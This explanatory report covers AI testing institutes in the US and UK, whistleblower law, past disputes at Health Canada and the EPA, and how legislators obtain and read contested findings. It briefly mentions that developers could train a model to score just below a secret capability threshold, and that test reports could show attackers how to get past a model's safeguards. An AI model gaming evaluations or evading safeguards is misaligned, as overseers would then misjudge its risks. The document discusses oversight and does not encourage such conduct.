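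In June 2015 the Cabinet Office's top official asked ministers for a formal direction over a £3 million grant to the charity Kids Company. Ministers insisted on paying, and the charity closed that August. Brecknell (2016), in *Publish accounting officers’ concerns on risky policies, say MPs*, reported that the Public Accounts Committee listed public funding for Kids Company among schemes that accounting officers had let continue "unchallenged". The procedure had worked in June, but it could not make up for officials' earlier failure to challenge the funding.

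A scientist at AISI cannot ask for a direction, and a disagreement over Larkfield's refusal rate would not justify one. But if ministers wanted to buy Larkfield's model for public hospitals, the accounting officer could cite the 40 harmful answers as a reason to doubt that the purchase was good value. Parliament's auditors would then learn of the objection, although the letter might include only one sentence about the institute's test.

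### What American law protects

Section 2302(b)(8) of title 5 of the U.S. Code forbids managers from punishing federal employees for disclosing information that they reasonably believe is evidence of:

- a violation of a law, rule or regulation
- gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds or an abuse of authority
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The law protects employees who are mistaken, provided their belief was reasonable. Since 2012 it has also covered reports that someone distorted or suppressed research or technical information, if doing so causes one of the problems on the list.

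Protection depends partly on who receives the information. A public disclosure is not protected if a statute specifically forbids it, or if the president has ordered the information kept secret for defence or foreign policy. Those exceptions do not apply to unclassified information that an employee gives to Congress, an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates retaliation. This matters for CAISI staff because federal employees can go to prison for publishing companies' trade secrets without authority. An employee with Larkfield's confidential transcripts would be much safer giving them to a congressional committee than to a newspaper.

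Disagreement with a policy is usually unprotected because the statute excludes communications about lawful policy choices, unless the employee reasonably believes that the communication reveals something on the statute's list. Without that exclusion, anyone overruled at work could claim protection from their manager. Courts test that belief by asking whether a disinterested observer who knew the same facts could reasonably reach the same conclusion. For a danger to the public, they consider how likely, imminent and serious the harm is.

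Teresa Chambers, who led the US Park Police, met this test with a specific claim. She told *The Washington Post* in 2003 that accidents had increased on a busy parkway, where often only two officers were on patrol instead of the recommended four. The government dismissed her in 2004. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, ordered her reinstatement seven years later.

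By the same reasoning, a staff member who says "Larkfield's safeguards should be stricter" is giving an opinion about policy, while one who says "This model gives nearly complete instructions for attacking hospital networks, and my manager cut that from our report" could well be making a protected disclosure.

Section 7211, which dates from 1912, protects employees' right to petition Congress or give it information, whether or not the information concerns wrongdoing. This right "may not be interfered with or denied", but the section does not specify a remedy, so an employee who faces retaliation for writing to a senator will usually have to bring the case under section 2302.

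A comparable British law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, protects staff who disclose dangers to health and safety, among other things. Since 2014 it has also protected some disclosures to MPs, but only on subjects in an official list that was not written with AI testing in mind. It does not protect disclosures that break the Official Secrets Act.

### The Schedule Policy/Career rule

In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for the federal workforce, made these rights harder to enforce for some American staff. It created a category called Schedule Policy/Career for career employees in "policy-influencing" posts, defined in its regulation as posts of a confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character. The Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons* (2026)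 put the number affected at about 50,000, or 2 percent of the federal workforce.

Employees moved into the category lose the usual procedures before dismissal and the right to appeal it. Managers still may not retaliate against whistleblowers, and OPM's director, Scott Kupor, replied to critics that "the whistleblower protections are there", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*. But under the rule, as OPM (2026) explained, the employing agency enforces the ban on retaliation instead of the Office of Special Counsel, so an employee who thinks the agency has retaliated must now ask that agency to investigate.

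Under the final rule, the president chooses the posts, not OPM, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted. A CAISI scientist who only measures what models can do has a good argument for being left out, but one who also drafts recommendations on safeguards has a weaker one. An employee who is moved involuntarily cannot appeal the move to the Merit Systems Protection Board, because the rule repealed the 2024 regulations that guaranteed such appeals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career*.

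The rule took effect on 9 March, according to COSSA's *OPM Final Rule Expands Excepted Service, Raises Workforce Concerns* (2026). Unions and a whistleblower group had updated their legal challenge on 4 March. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 24 June, also cites an executive order the president signed that month.

Courts have also considered a related claim that Article II of the Constitution lets the president dismiss career staff regardless of civil service laws. Judge Jesse Furman rejected it in October (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). In December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's challenge proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). Neither case decides whether the new schedule is lawful, but both bear on how far Congress can protect career staff from dismissal.

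### The gaps analysis at Health Canada

Canadian scientists had no whistleblower statute to protect them when they challenged Monsanto's bovine growth hormone in the 1990s. The drug, rbST, makes cows produce more milk. The FDA approved it in 1993, but Health Canada, the ministry that approves veterinary drugs, was still considering it in 1998.

In April 1998 a team of Health Canada scientists completed an internal review of the file, called a gaps analysis, that compared the evidence the ministry would normally expect with what it had received. Monsanto had not carried out the usual long-term toxicity studies, because regulators assumed that people who drank the milk would not absorb the hormone. The team pointed to a 90-day study in which some rats developed antibodies after swallowing the hormone, a sign that it might have reached the bloodstream. Some male rats also had thyroid cysts.

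The team wrote that the data could not rule out harm from the milk, and they identified the missing studies. They did not claim that the milk would harm anyone. Canadian law required a sponsor to show that its drug was safe, so the team was making a technical judgment about whether Monsanto had met an existing standard.

That October, Shiv Chopra, Margaret Haydon and other Health Canada scientists told a Senate committee that managers had pressed them to approve drugs without enough evidence. Senators could ask Health Canada whether a particular study existed, although they could not easily verify what someone had said in a private meeting.

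Health Canada refused the drug in January 1999, after two outside panels had reported:

| Source | Main subject | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Staff gaps analysis | Human safety | The data did not settle the question |
| Panel from the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons | Human safety | No significant risk to people |
| Panel from the Canadian Veterinary Medical Association | Cows' health | Up to 25% more udder infections and 50% more lameness, with more infertility |

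The ministry's official reason for refusing the drug was the harm to cows, not the gaps analysis, and the medical panel disagreed with the team's main concern. The scientists probably still influenced the outcome, because their analysis and testimony made it hard for Health Canada to approve the drug quietly. But the veterinary panel's findings alone might have been enough to stop it.

### What happened to the scientists

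Health Canada reprimanded Chopra and Haydon for criticising its drug approvals in a television interview in 1998. The Federal Court overturned the reprimands in 2000, holding that public servants owe their employer loyalty but can speak publicly about legitimate health or safety concerns.

Haydon had less success defending a second criticism. In 2001 she told a newspaper that Canada's ban on Brazilian beef was political rather than a health measure, and Health Canada suspended her for ten days. An adjudicator reduced the suspension to five days, and the courts upheld the shorter suspension. Unlike her first criticism, which was about the kind of drug reviews she worked on, this one was about the government's motives in a dispute with Brazil.

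In July 2004 Health Canada dismissed Chopra, Haydon and their colleague Gérard Lambert for insubordination. The scientists saw the dismissals as punishment for speaking out, which the ministry denied. In 2011 a labour adjudicator upheld the dismissals of Chopra and Haydon but ordered the ministry to reinstate Lambert. Chopra and Haydon did not regain their jobs through later legal challenges.

The dismissals came more than five years after the hormone decision, with several other disputes in between, so they are weak evidence that the gaps analysis itself led to anyone's dismissal. They do show that being right to speak once does not protect an employee in a later dispute about assigned work. Canada's first whistleblower statute for public servants came into force in 2007.

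### The chemical reviewers at EPA

American companies must notify EPA before they make a new industrial chemical, and the agency normally has 90 days to assess the risk. In June 2021 four EPA scientists complained that managers had altered their assessments. They alleged that someone had deleted or played down hazards such as cancer and harm to unborn children, sometimes without telling the scientist who had written the assessment.

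Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that supports government whistleblowers, helped them take the complaint to EPA's inspector general and to Representative Ro Khanna, who then chaired a House environment subcommittee. They had kept emails and other records, so an investigator could compare a reviewer's draft with the final version and ask who had made each change.

In 2023 the inspector general found that the programme lacked complete guidance for making consistent and transparent decisions. In September 2024 the office substantiated three scientists' claims that managers had retaliated against them for scientific disagreements, through measures such as worse performance ratings and transfers to other work.

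Those findings support the reviewers' account of how managers treated them, but they do not show that every deleted hazard was real. An early draft may overstate a risk, and managers can properly correct a reviewer's mistake. But if Congress sees only the final assessment, it can't tell whether managers corrected an error or suppressed a valid concern. EPA could solve much of this problem by keeping every version, with a record of who made each change and why.

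### The 2025 declaration of dissent

On 30 June 2025 more than 200 EPA employees issued a public declaration of dissent addressed to the agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin. Many signed by name, and others signed anonymously. They accused EPA's leaders of ignoring scientific consensus to benefit polluters, creating a culture of fear and undermining public trust. They also objected to plans to dismantle the agency's research office and to cuts in programmes for vulnerable communities.

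Within days EPA put about 140 signatories on paid leave while it investigated them. It accused them of undermining the administration's agenda and objected that some had used their official titles. By early September it had moved to dismiss several and had suspended dozens of others without pay. In December, six former employees appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, arguing that the agency had violated their right to free speech.

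Much of the declaration concerned what EPA's priorities should be, which section 2302 does not usually protect. A claim that leaders ignored scientific consensus could be a protected disclosure, but only if it included details of a particular decision and the law it broke or the danger it caused. Section 7211 would have been a better fit if the signatories had addressed their petition to Congress.

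### Does a specific record protect its author?

The three groups make a rough comparison possible:

| | Health Canada scientists | EPA chemical reviewers | EPA declaration signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Particular studies were missing | Managers altered particular assessments | Leaders were harming the agency's mission |
| What outsiders could check | The list of missing studies | Emails and earlier drafts | Some decisions, but not a single technical record |
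| Official response to the claim | Outside panels, then refusal of the drug for another reason | Inspector general's investigations | Investigation of the signatories |
| Effect on staff | Three dismissed in 2004, one reinstated | Retaliation against three | Leave, suspensions and some dismissals |

Being specific did not prevent retaliation. The Canadian scientists and the EPA reviewers suffered professionally, and the reviewers waited more than three years for the inspector general to confirm it. David Graham, whose superiors disparaged him over Vioxx, kept his job at the FDA, but he had a powerful senator's support. Specific evidence helped more afterwards, because it gave investigators something to compare with the agency's account.

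The signatories also fared differently because they criticised the agency's political leaders by name and in public, while the reviewers complained about middle managers to an official investigator. The attitude of those leaders mattered, too. Under the same president, staff at the National Institutes of Health had published a similar declaration three weeks before EPA's. Their director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that respectful dissent in science was productive and later met some of them.

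In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees write as part of their job. When they speak as private citizens on a matter of public concern, courts weigh their interest in speaking against the government's interest in running an efficient service. A general protest can therefore have a constitutional defence that an official risk assessment lacks, although the assessment is more likely to qualify for protection under the whistleblower statute.

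A CAISI scientist has reason to keep test results separate from policy arguments. A dated memo could list the 30 answers that Larkfield's software had passed, what each one would help an attacker do, and what a manager removed from the institute's report. An argument that Congress should require independent testing belongs in a separate private letter. If the scientist combines them, a manager can more easily dismiss the test results as part of a policy dispute.

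## When government withholds findings, and what lawmakers can do

Staff who record a dissent or make a protected disclosure usually bring lawmakers a particular finding. In June 2026, White House officials reportedly withheld a whole series by telling CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Britain has had no comparable order, but a Commons committee spent that summer trying to arrange a meeting with AISI.

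### CAISI from April to November 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI and lost the job four days later. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House stepped in to remove him, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him the same month. In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why.

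On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only has to be consulted.

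A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including White House National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. CAISI would continue testing models internally. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story.

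Fall resigned on 20 July. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios but gave no reason (Quartz, 2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST in June, took over as the center's acting director. The department promised a permanent replacement within weeks, but the center still had none in November.

By October the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. That month Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials, who would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. On 8 November the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to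 a White House office.

The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation and Raman's appointment on the record, but the June instruction and the informal reporting line come from unnamed sources. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. Accounts differ on when the White House became involved. The Associated Press called the arrangement new, but a senior Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier, which would be April.

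### What did the June order stop?

The Associated Press wrote that the center "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, to judge by the list of publications that NIST keeps:

| Type of publication | Before the June order | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of Chinese models | Several DeepSeek models, Kimi K2 Thinking | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 (with UK AISI), GLM-5.3 |
| Findings on Chinese censorship | Yes, for DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking | Not among the four subjects of the GLM-5.2 report |
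| Assessments devoted to an American model | None listed under the CAISI name | None listed |
| Guidance on testing | Several documents | Incident response; a draft on measuring how much AI helps its users |

The draft guidance appeared on 24 November and is open for comment until February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). In October the company Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks it had made with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Outsiders can use both to learn how to test a model, but neither is a government finding about a particular American product.

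Officials may have blocked reports on American models and let those on Chinese models through. CAISI had a standing instruction in the president's AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of Chinese models. It released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, nine days after it finished testing, so nobody can have held that report back for long.

The published record fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because CAISI had not been publishing assessments of American models before June either. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations and published only a handful. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. If the order stopped a report on an American model, that report would have been the first under the CAISI name, and nobody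 outside government can say whether it existed. The order also didn't remove every result about American products, since the GLM-5.2 report still included scores for named Anthropic and OpenAI models.

The most visible omission concerns Chinese models. Representative Ro Khanna complained in an August letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, that CAISI had stopped reporting on censorship and propaganda. CAISI had described Kimi K2 Thinking as "highly censored in Chinese" in an earlier report. Khanna did not say exactly when CAISI stopped reporting these findings, so the June order may not be the cause. Omitting them does not obviously benefit American developers.

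The pause may have ended in July, or it may have covered only models that agencies expected to test under the new classified process. Either way, the order probably did less to end an existing practice than to discourage CAISI from starting one that would have been more useful to Congress.

Even before this order, NIST withheld a completed study in which testers tried to make AI systems misbehave. The Decoder, citing *WIRED*, reported that people familiar with the study said it was withheld to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such work had been "very difficult" under President Biden too.

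### The security case for secrecy

*The Wall Street Journal* linked the pause to fears that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A report that explains how testers got past a model's safeguards could help an attacker do the same. The government also has good reason to keep its threshold for a "covered" model secret, since developers who knew the exact test could train a model to score just below the cutoff.

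Confidentiality also helps keep voluntary testing going, because a company that expected a critical report before every launch might stop providing its models for testing. The executive order promises to protect developers' intellectual property and allows nondisclosure requirements.

These are strong reasons to withhold methods and to delay a result until the company has repaired the fault, but weaker reasons to withhold the result permanently. If an institute announced that it had found 40 harmful answers where Larkfield had reported 10, attackers would learn that the safeguards were weaker than advertised but not how to get past them. Secrecy makes even less sense for models that anyone can download, because other people can run the same tests.

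The order does not go as far as the reported instruction. It says agencies should share their classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it doesn't mention CAISI's reports or tell anyone to stop publishing them. It also doesn't mention giving the assessments to Congress.

Classification could also make it riskier for staff to approach Congress themselves. Federal whistleblower law protects an employee who gives a committee evidence of a serious danger if the information is unclassified. If the information is classified, that protection applies only when the agency that classified it is outside the intelligence community. The NSA is part of that community, so an employee worried about a classified NSA assessment would be safer going to an inspector general.

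The White House has kept the testing framework largely secret as well. On 3 August it announced that the framework was final but did not say when companies would start using it, Wang reported. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the documents. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly". The administration reached an agreement with the group in September but later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A committee that wants to know what the government measures may therefore have to ask for the test design as well as the results.

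### Would being closer to the president help?

Supporters of the move told the Associated Press it could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made.

Events earlier in the year support this argument. CAISI had apparently tested the affected model only days before the government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on the model's abilities. Transformer found that these tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. An institute whose results reach those people directly might have more influence.

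The British comparison is less clear. AISI has close links to the Prime Minister, and its chief technology officer also served as his AI adviser. But it also has more than three times CAISI's staff and far more money. Reports by the Associated Press and Transformer both imply that AISI has $80 million to $90 million a year. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at $10 million, while Transformer counted $15 million, including part of a federal loan. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISI. Some of AISI's influence must come from its ability to find such vulnerabilities.

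Critics of the move worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. No published evidence shows that it has changed a finding, but an informal reporting line would make such changes hard to detect. If a White House adviser phones a scientist to ask for a softer sentence, there may be no earlier version on file and no signed reason for the change. Congress also tends to have more trouble getting documents and testimony from White House staff than from a department. If the center moves closer to the president, a formal arrangement with written comments on draft reports would be safer than an informal one.

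### AISI's missing meeting

In Britain, the difficulty has been getting access to AISI's staff. On 8 July 2026, the Business and Trade Committee held the final hearing of its inquiry into AI and the future of work. Three ministers, Kanishka Narayan, Kate Dearden and Blair McDougall, made up the ministerial panel. Narayan, then the minister for AI, answered for the government's dealings with the developers whose models AISI tests, and no AISI official was on the panel with him.

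That month the committee also asked to meet the institute, which took almost two months to reply and then offered a date during a recess. On 7 September the committee's chair, Byrne, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain, and copied in the minister. He called the meeting "central" to the evidence the committee needed to finish its inquiry, and asked for a date in a sitting week and a reply by 15 September.

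A two-month silence has the same effect on an inquiry whatever the reason for it, but AISI may have had an innocent one. The new Prime Minister moved it to a different department in July, so its staff might not have known who had to approve a meeting with MPs.

It is unclear whether the meeting took place before the renamed committee published its report in November. The report covered AISI's limited powers, and later that month the Prime Minister released the institute's letter on the risks of advanced AI. Neither the report nor the letter gave members a chance to question the people who run the tests.

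Byrne had asked for a meeting rather than a formal evidence session. People can speak more frankly in a private meeting, but a formal invitation would have created a public record sooner. If the institute had declined or sent a minister instead, under the guidance that lets ministers choose witnesses, the committee could have reported that to the House.

### Letters that are hard to avoid answering

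Two members of Congress wrote letters in response to the reported order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 30 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that publication both helped American companies and warned businesses about insecure Chinese models, and he asked the two directors to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August with four questions and asked for answers by 1 September.

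The two letters had different strengths. Budd wrote to Cairncross, who had reportedly helped to give the order, and made a case that the administration might accept. But he set no deadline, and an official could truthfully answer that CAISI was publishing as much as possible. Khanna's request was harder to evade because he asked for "the specific justifications" for removing the directors, deleting the web page and blocking the reports. But he addressed it to Lutnick, who may not have made all of those decisions.

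CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment 17 days after Budd's letter. The timing is weak evidence that the letter worked, because CAISI was already testing the model when he wrote it.

Neither letter asked how many reports the government was holding back. A committee could find out a good deal with questions that have short answers and reveal nothing useful to an attacker:

1. How many evaluations of publicly released models has the center completed since 2 June 2026, and how many has it published?
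2. For each unpublished one, is the reason classification, a company's confidentiality or something else?
3. Who decided not to publish it, and on what date?
4. In how many cases did the center's result differ from the developer's published figure?

The fourth question addresses the disagreement with industry without naming a company. The missing reports would matter less if the answer were "none", but an answer of "six" would give members a reason to ask for those six in private.

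Because Khanna is in the minority party, his options are limited if nobody replies. A committee chair can usually call a hearing or issue a subpoena, but the senior minority member generally cannot. A letter signed by both the chair and the senior minority member is therefore more useful, and members of both parties have wanted CAISI to publish more.

### What a closed briefing can and cannot do

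A committee can hear classified or commercially sensitive findings in closed session. This addresses most of the security argument for withholding them, because elected members can learn the findings without exposing them to attackers.

Members of Congress can see classified information because of their office, but their aides need security clearances. A member could therefore have to assess a technical result without help from the aide who understands it, if that aide isn't cleared. The member also can't show the result to an outside expert or quote it in a debate when the company repeats its claim. Since the executive branch decides what to present, a briefing may cover the models that performed well and leave out the rest.

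Committees can guard against some of this by asking for the complete list of evaluations beforehand and for the people who ran the tests to attend. They can also ask the agency for one sentence that members may use in public. For Larkfield, it might be "The government's tests did not reproduce the company's published refusal rate." That would not reveal the 1,000 requests or the missing step in the attack plans.

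### What the House bill would require

A letter or briefing depends on the cooperation of whoever holds office, so a law could last longer. On 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would give CAISI a basis in statute and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The text is in the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

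| Question | Answer in the text of 22 June |
|---|---|
| Must the center evaluate models? | Yes, American and foreign ones, but companies would make testing agreements voluntarily |
| Must it publish the evaluations? | No. The director "may" publish them |
| Can it publish information a company gives it? | Only with the company's consent |
| Can the public get that information through a freedom of information request? | No |
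| Must it report to Congress? | The Commerce Secretary would report once a year to one committee in each house |
| Must that report include test results? | No |
| Can it regulate companies? | No |
| What protects the director from dismissal? | Nothing |
| How long would it last? | Five years |

The bill would make it harder to abolish the center quietly. Transformer was partly right to argue that a basis in law would help insulate the center from political pressure. But if the bill had been in force in June, the White House could still have pressed the director not to publish, and removed a director who refused. Some financial regulators have stronger protection, because by law nobody else in the executive can require them to submit their testimony for approval.

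The consent rule could make the published record even more one-sided. The center could publish what it finds in a Chinese open-weight model it downloads, because the developer has not given it anything. But an American company that lends the center an unreleased model could refuse consent to publish the information it supplied. The text does not make clear whether that information would include the center's own test results, though a company with a bad result would argue that it does. The rule bars making the information public, but does not expressly stop the center from showing it to a committee in private.

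The center's director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office, but would have no matching right to send them to Congress. Instead, the Commerce Secretary would send Congress an annual report, which would have to cover the budget, staffing, competition with foreign rivals and worrying new AI abilities. A secretary could meet all these requirements without revealing that the center disagreed with a company.

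The committee mostly debated money. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the current budget. Obernolte thought the center needed about $100 million, and he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it. Kratsios later told him, in July, that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. More money would pay for more testing, but lawmakers would not necessarily see more of the results.

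Congress could change that with a duty to publish or explain. For example, the law could require the director to publish each evaluation of a released model within 60 days, or send it to both committees in confidence with the reason for withholding it. An outright duty to publish would be simpler, but companies might stop lending their models in response. Allowing the director to send a confidential copy instead would reduce that risk, and the committees would still see the findings, though they couldn't discuss them publicly.

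### The legislature's own analysts

Lawmakers can also turn to their own analysts, whose offices differ in how they treat disputes and how much they rely on what the executive publishes.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study technical questions for its committees. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it. For each major study the office assembled a panel of outside experts and interested groups, often including companies and their critics. Panel members commented on drafts but didn't have to agree with the result, and the office took sole responsibility for it. The office set out what different policies would do and left the choice to Congress.

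A new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Critics said its studies took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere, and some Republicans thought it leaned towards the Democrats. The complaint about speed was often fair, since a major study could take more than a year. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it.

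The Government Accountability Office has taken over some of this work and set up a science and technology team in 2019. Its main advantage in a dispute is its right to see agencies' records. In most cases it can sue an agency that refuses, but not over activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence. It sends the agency a draft before publishing, and normally prints the agency's written reply in the report along with its own response. Readers can then see both sides of a disagreement, much as they can in a good dissent file.

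The Congressional Research Service works faster but has less access. Its report on Executive Order 14409 came out on 9 July, five weeks after the president signed the order. The analysts pointed out that the order did not define a "covered frontier model" and that voluntary testing would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. They wrote that Congress "might consider" whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release, but they didn't recommend either. The service's managers review its drafts, and it does not routinely send them to outside referees.

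Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology has served both Houses since 1989. Its best-known product is a briefing of about four pages, based on published research and interviews with people in universities, government and industry. Outside experts review the draft. The office describes where experts disagree and how good the evidence is, but does not recommend a policy.

| Office | Who reviews drafts | How it handles a dispute between an agency and a company | Can it say who is right? |
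|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment (closed) | Outside panel and other experts | Brought both sides onto a panel and set out options | On technical points, yes; on policy, no |
| Government Accountability Office | Its own staff, then the agency | Checks the agency's records and methods, and prints its reply | Yes, and it can recommend changes to the agency |
| Congressional Research Service | Its own managers | Explains both positions and the choices for Congress | On facts, yes, though cautiously; it makes no recommendations |
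| Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | Outside experts | Summarises the evidence and the disagreement | It can say which evidence is stronger, but makes no recommendations |

Suppose a committee asked each office about Larkfield's 10 harmful answers and the institute's 40. The British office and the Congressional Research Service could explain that the two counts treat incomplete attack plans differently, but only if the institute had published its count or someone was willing to describe it. When an agency stops publishing, these two offices lose much of the information they rely on. The Government Accountability Office could ask an American institute for the 1,000 answers and check whether staff had followed their own marking rules. This check would probably take months, so it would be more useful for deciding how the institute should be run than for a vote next week.

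### Pressure on the Congressional Research Service

Analysts who work for a legislature face more risk from legislators than from ministers. In September 2012 Thomas Hungerford, an economist at the Congressional Research Service, published a report on American tax rates since 1945. He found no clear link between cuts in the top rates and economic growth, but the cuts were associated with a larger share of income going to the richest households. Republicans were then campaigning for lower taxes in a presidential election.

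Republican senators objected to the report's methods and to phrases such as "tax cuts for the rich". The service withdrew it within weeks, against the advice of its own economics managers, according to *The New York Times*. The senators' point about method was reasonable, since a link between tax rates and growth over 65 years does not by itself prove cause. But that was a reason to publish a reply or a clearer explanation. Withdrawing the report left members with less evidence just before the election.

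The service reissued the report in December, after the election, with softer wording and the same main conclusion. In 2012 it did not release its reports to the public, so most people learned of the withdrawal from the newspaper. A 2018 law requires it to put most of its reports online, which makes a missing one much easier to notice. The law exempts confidential memos to individual members, so the public would still not know if a senator had persuaded an analyst to soften one.

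## How lawmakers read contested evidence

Committee members could misread AISI's recount of Larkfield's answers even if it reached them uncut. Researchers have run experiments on how politicians, officials, doctors and the public interpret evidence. The results are relevant to choices technical staff make in every report, such as whether to name a study's funder or say outright which side is right.

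### Politicians misread figures that contradict their views

In November 2014 researchers invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take an online survey, and 954 replied. Councillors first said whether they preferred public or private providers of public services. Later they saw invented figures on people's satisfaction with two schools, or two road maintenance suppliers, and had to say which performed better. The figures were counts, so councillors had to work out the rates themselves. The schools' satisfaction rates were 84 and 75 percent, so only one answer was correct.

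Some councillors saw the providers labelled "public" and "private", while others saw neutral names such as "A" and "B". The estimates for labelled providers describe councillors with the strongest views:

| What councillors saw | Share who chose the better provider |
|---|---|
| Neutral names | 73–77% |
| "Public" and "private", with figures that suited their views | 84–98% |
| "Public" and "private", with figures that contradicted their views | 38–61% |

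Councillors were right 38 percent of the time, less than the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the names were neutral, their political views made no detectable difference.

The researchers then tested whether more evidence would help. They gave councillors results for one, three or five kinds of injury treated at a public and a private rehabilitation centre, with one centre always clearly ahead. When the private centre was better, the gap between councillors who welcomed that answer and those who didn't grew from 28 to 50 percentage points. Extra evidence mostly helped councillors who already liked the conclusion. The gap widened by a statistically significant amount only when the private centre was ahead, so it is safer to conclude that more evidence did not reduce the bias than that it made the bias worse.

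The participants were local politicians, most of them part-time, and their answers had no consequences. A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens showed broadly similar bias, but extra evidence did not widen the gap among them. Some councillors may also have relied on what they knew about real schools, although they were told to judge by the figures.

The result with neutral names is the most useful one for technical staff. A committee's adviser could show members some of the 30 disputed answers before telling them which ones Larkfield's software had passed, and ask whether an attack plan with one step missing is harmful. Members would then commit to a definition before they knew which side it favoured. They would still need the names afterwards to judge Larkfield's claim. Staff should also print rates alongside counts, although the Danish researchers did not test whether this helps.

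Asking politicians to justify how they interpret evidence seems to do little to reduce their bias. Christensen and Moynihan asked Danish local politicians and members of the public to justify their reading of figures on schools and care for the elderly. This reduced bias among the public but not among the politicians. Bias fell most among citizens with a strong interest in politics, so the researchers suspect that the job, rather than the kind of person who seeks it, makes politicians resistant.

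### The same briefing from a staffer and from a lobbyist

Politicians do respond to evidence under other conditions. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) ran an experiment with 76 members of the lower house of an American state legislature. A staffer from the bipartisan Veterans Caucus briefed each member on four randomly chosen bills out of 16 affecting veterans. The staffer used a one-page report on the current law, the problem, the proposed solution and the cost.

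Members cosponsored (publicly signed as supporters) 13.5 percent of the bills on which they had a briefing and 8.1 percent of the others. The effect was about the same for bills that reached a vote, which members would have heard of anyway, so the briefings probably did more than make members aware of the bills.

One of the 16 bills had a serious drafting error, which the briefings pointed out. The sponsor later corrected the error. Among members who had not received the briefing, 93 percent voted for the amended bill, and support was about 17 points lower among those who had received it. Of all the experiments, this one is the closest to a government adviser reporting a fault, but the evidence comes from a single bill that Zelizer singled out afterwards.

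Conditions in this legislature favoured the briefings. It had no veterans committee, and no registered lobbyist represented veterans, so members had few other sources of information. The briefings mainly influenced members who already tended to support the sponsor's bills.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) reports an experiment run in the same legislature the following year. A caucus staffer briefed some members, and a citizen advocate who was a disabled veteran gave others the same information face to face. The staffer raised cosponsorship by about 4 percentage points, after an adjustment for two popular bills that had by chance gone mostly to the staffer. The advocate had no detectable effect.

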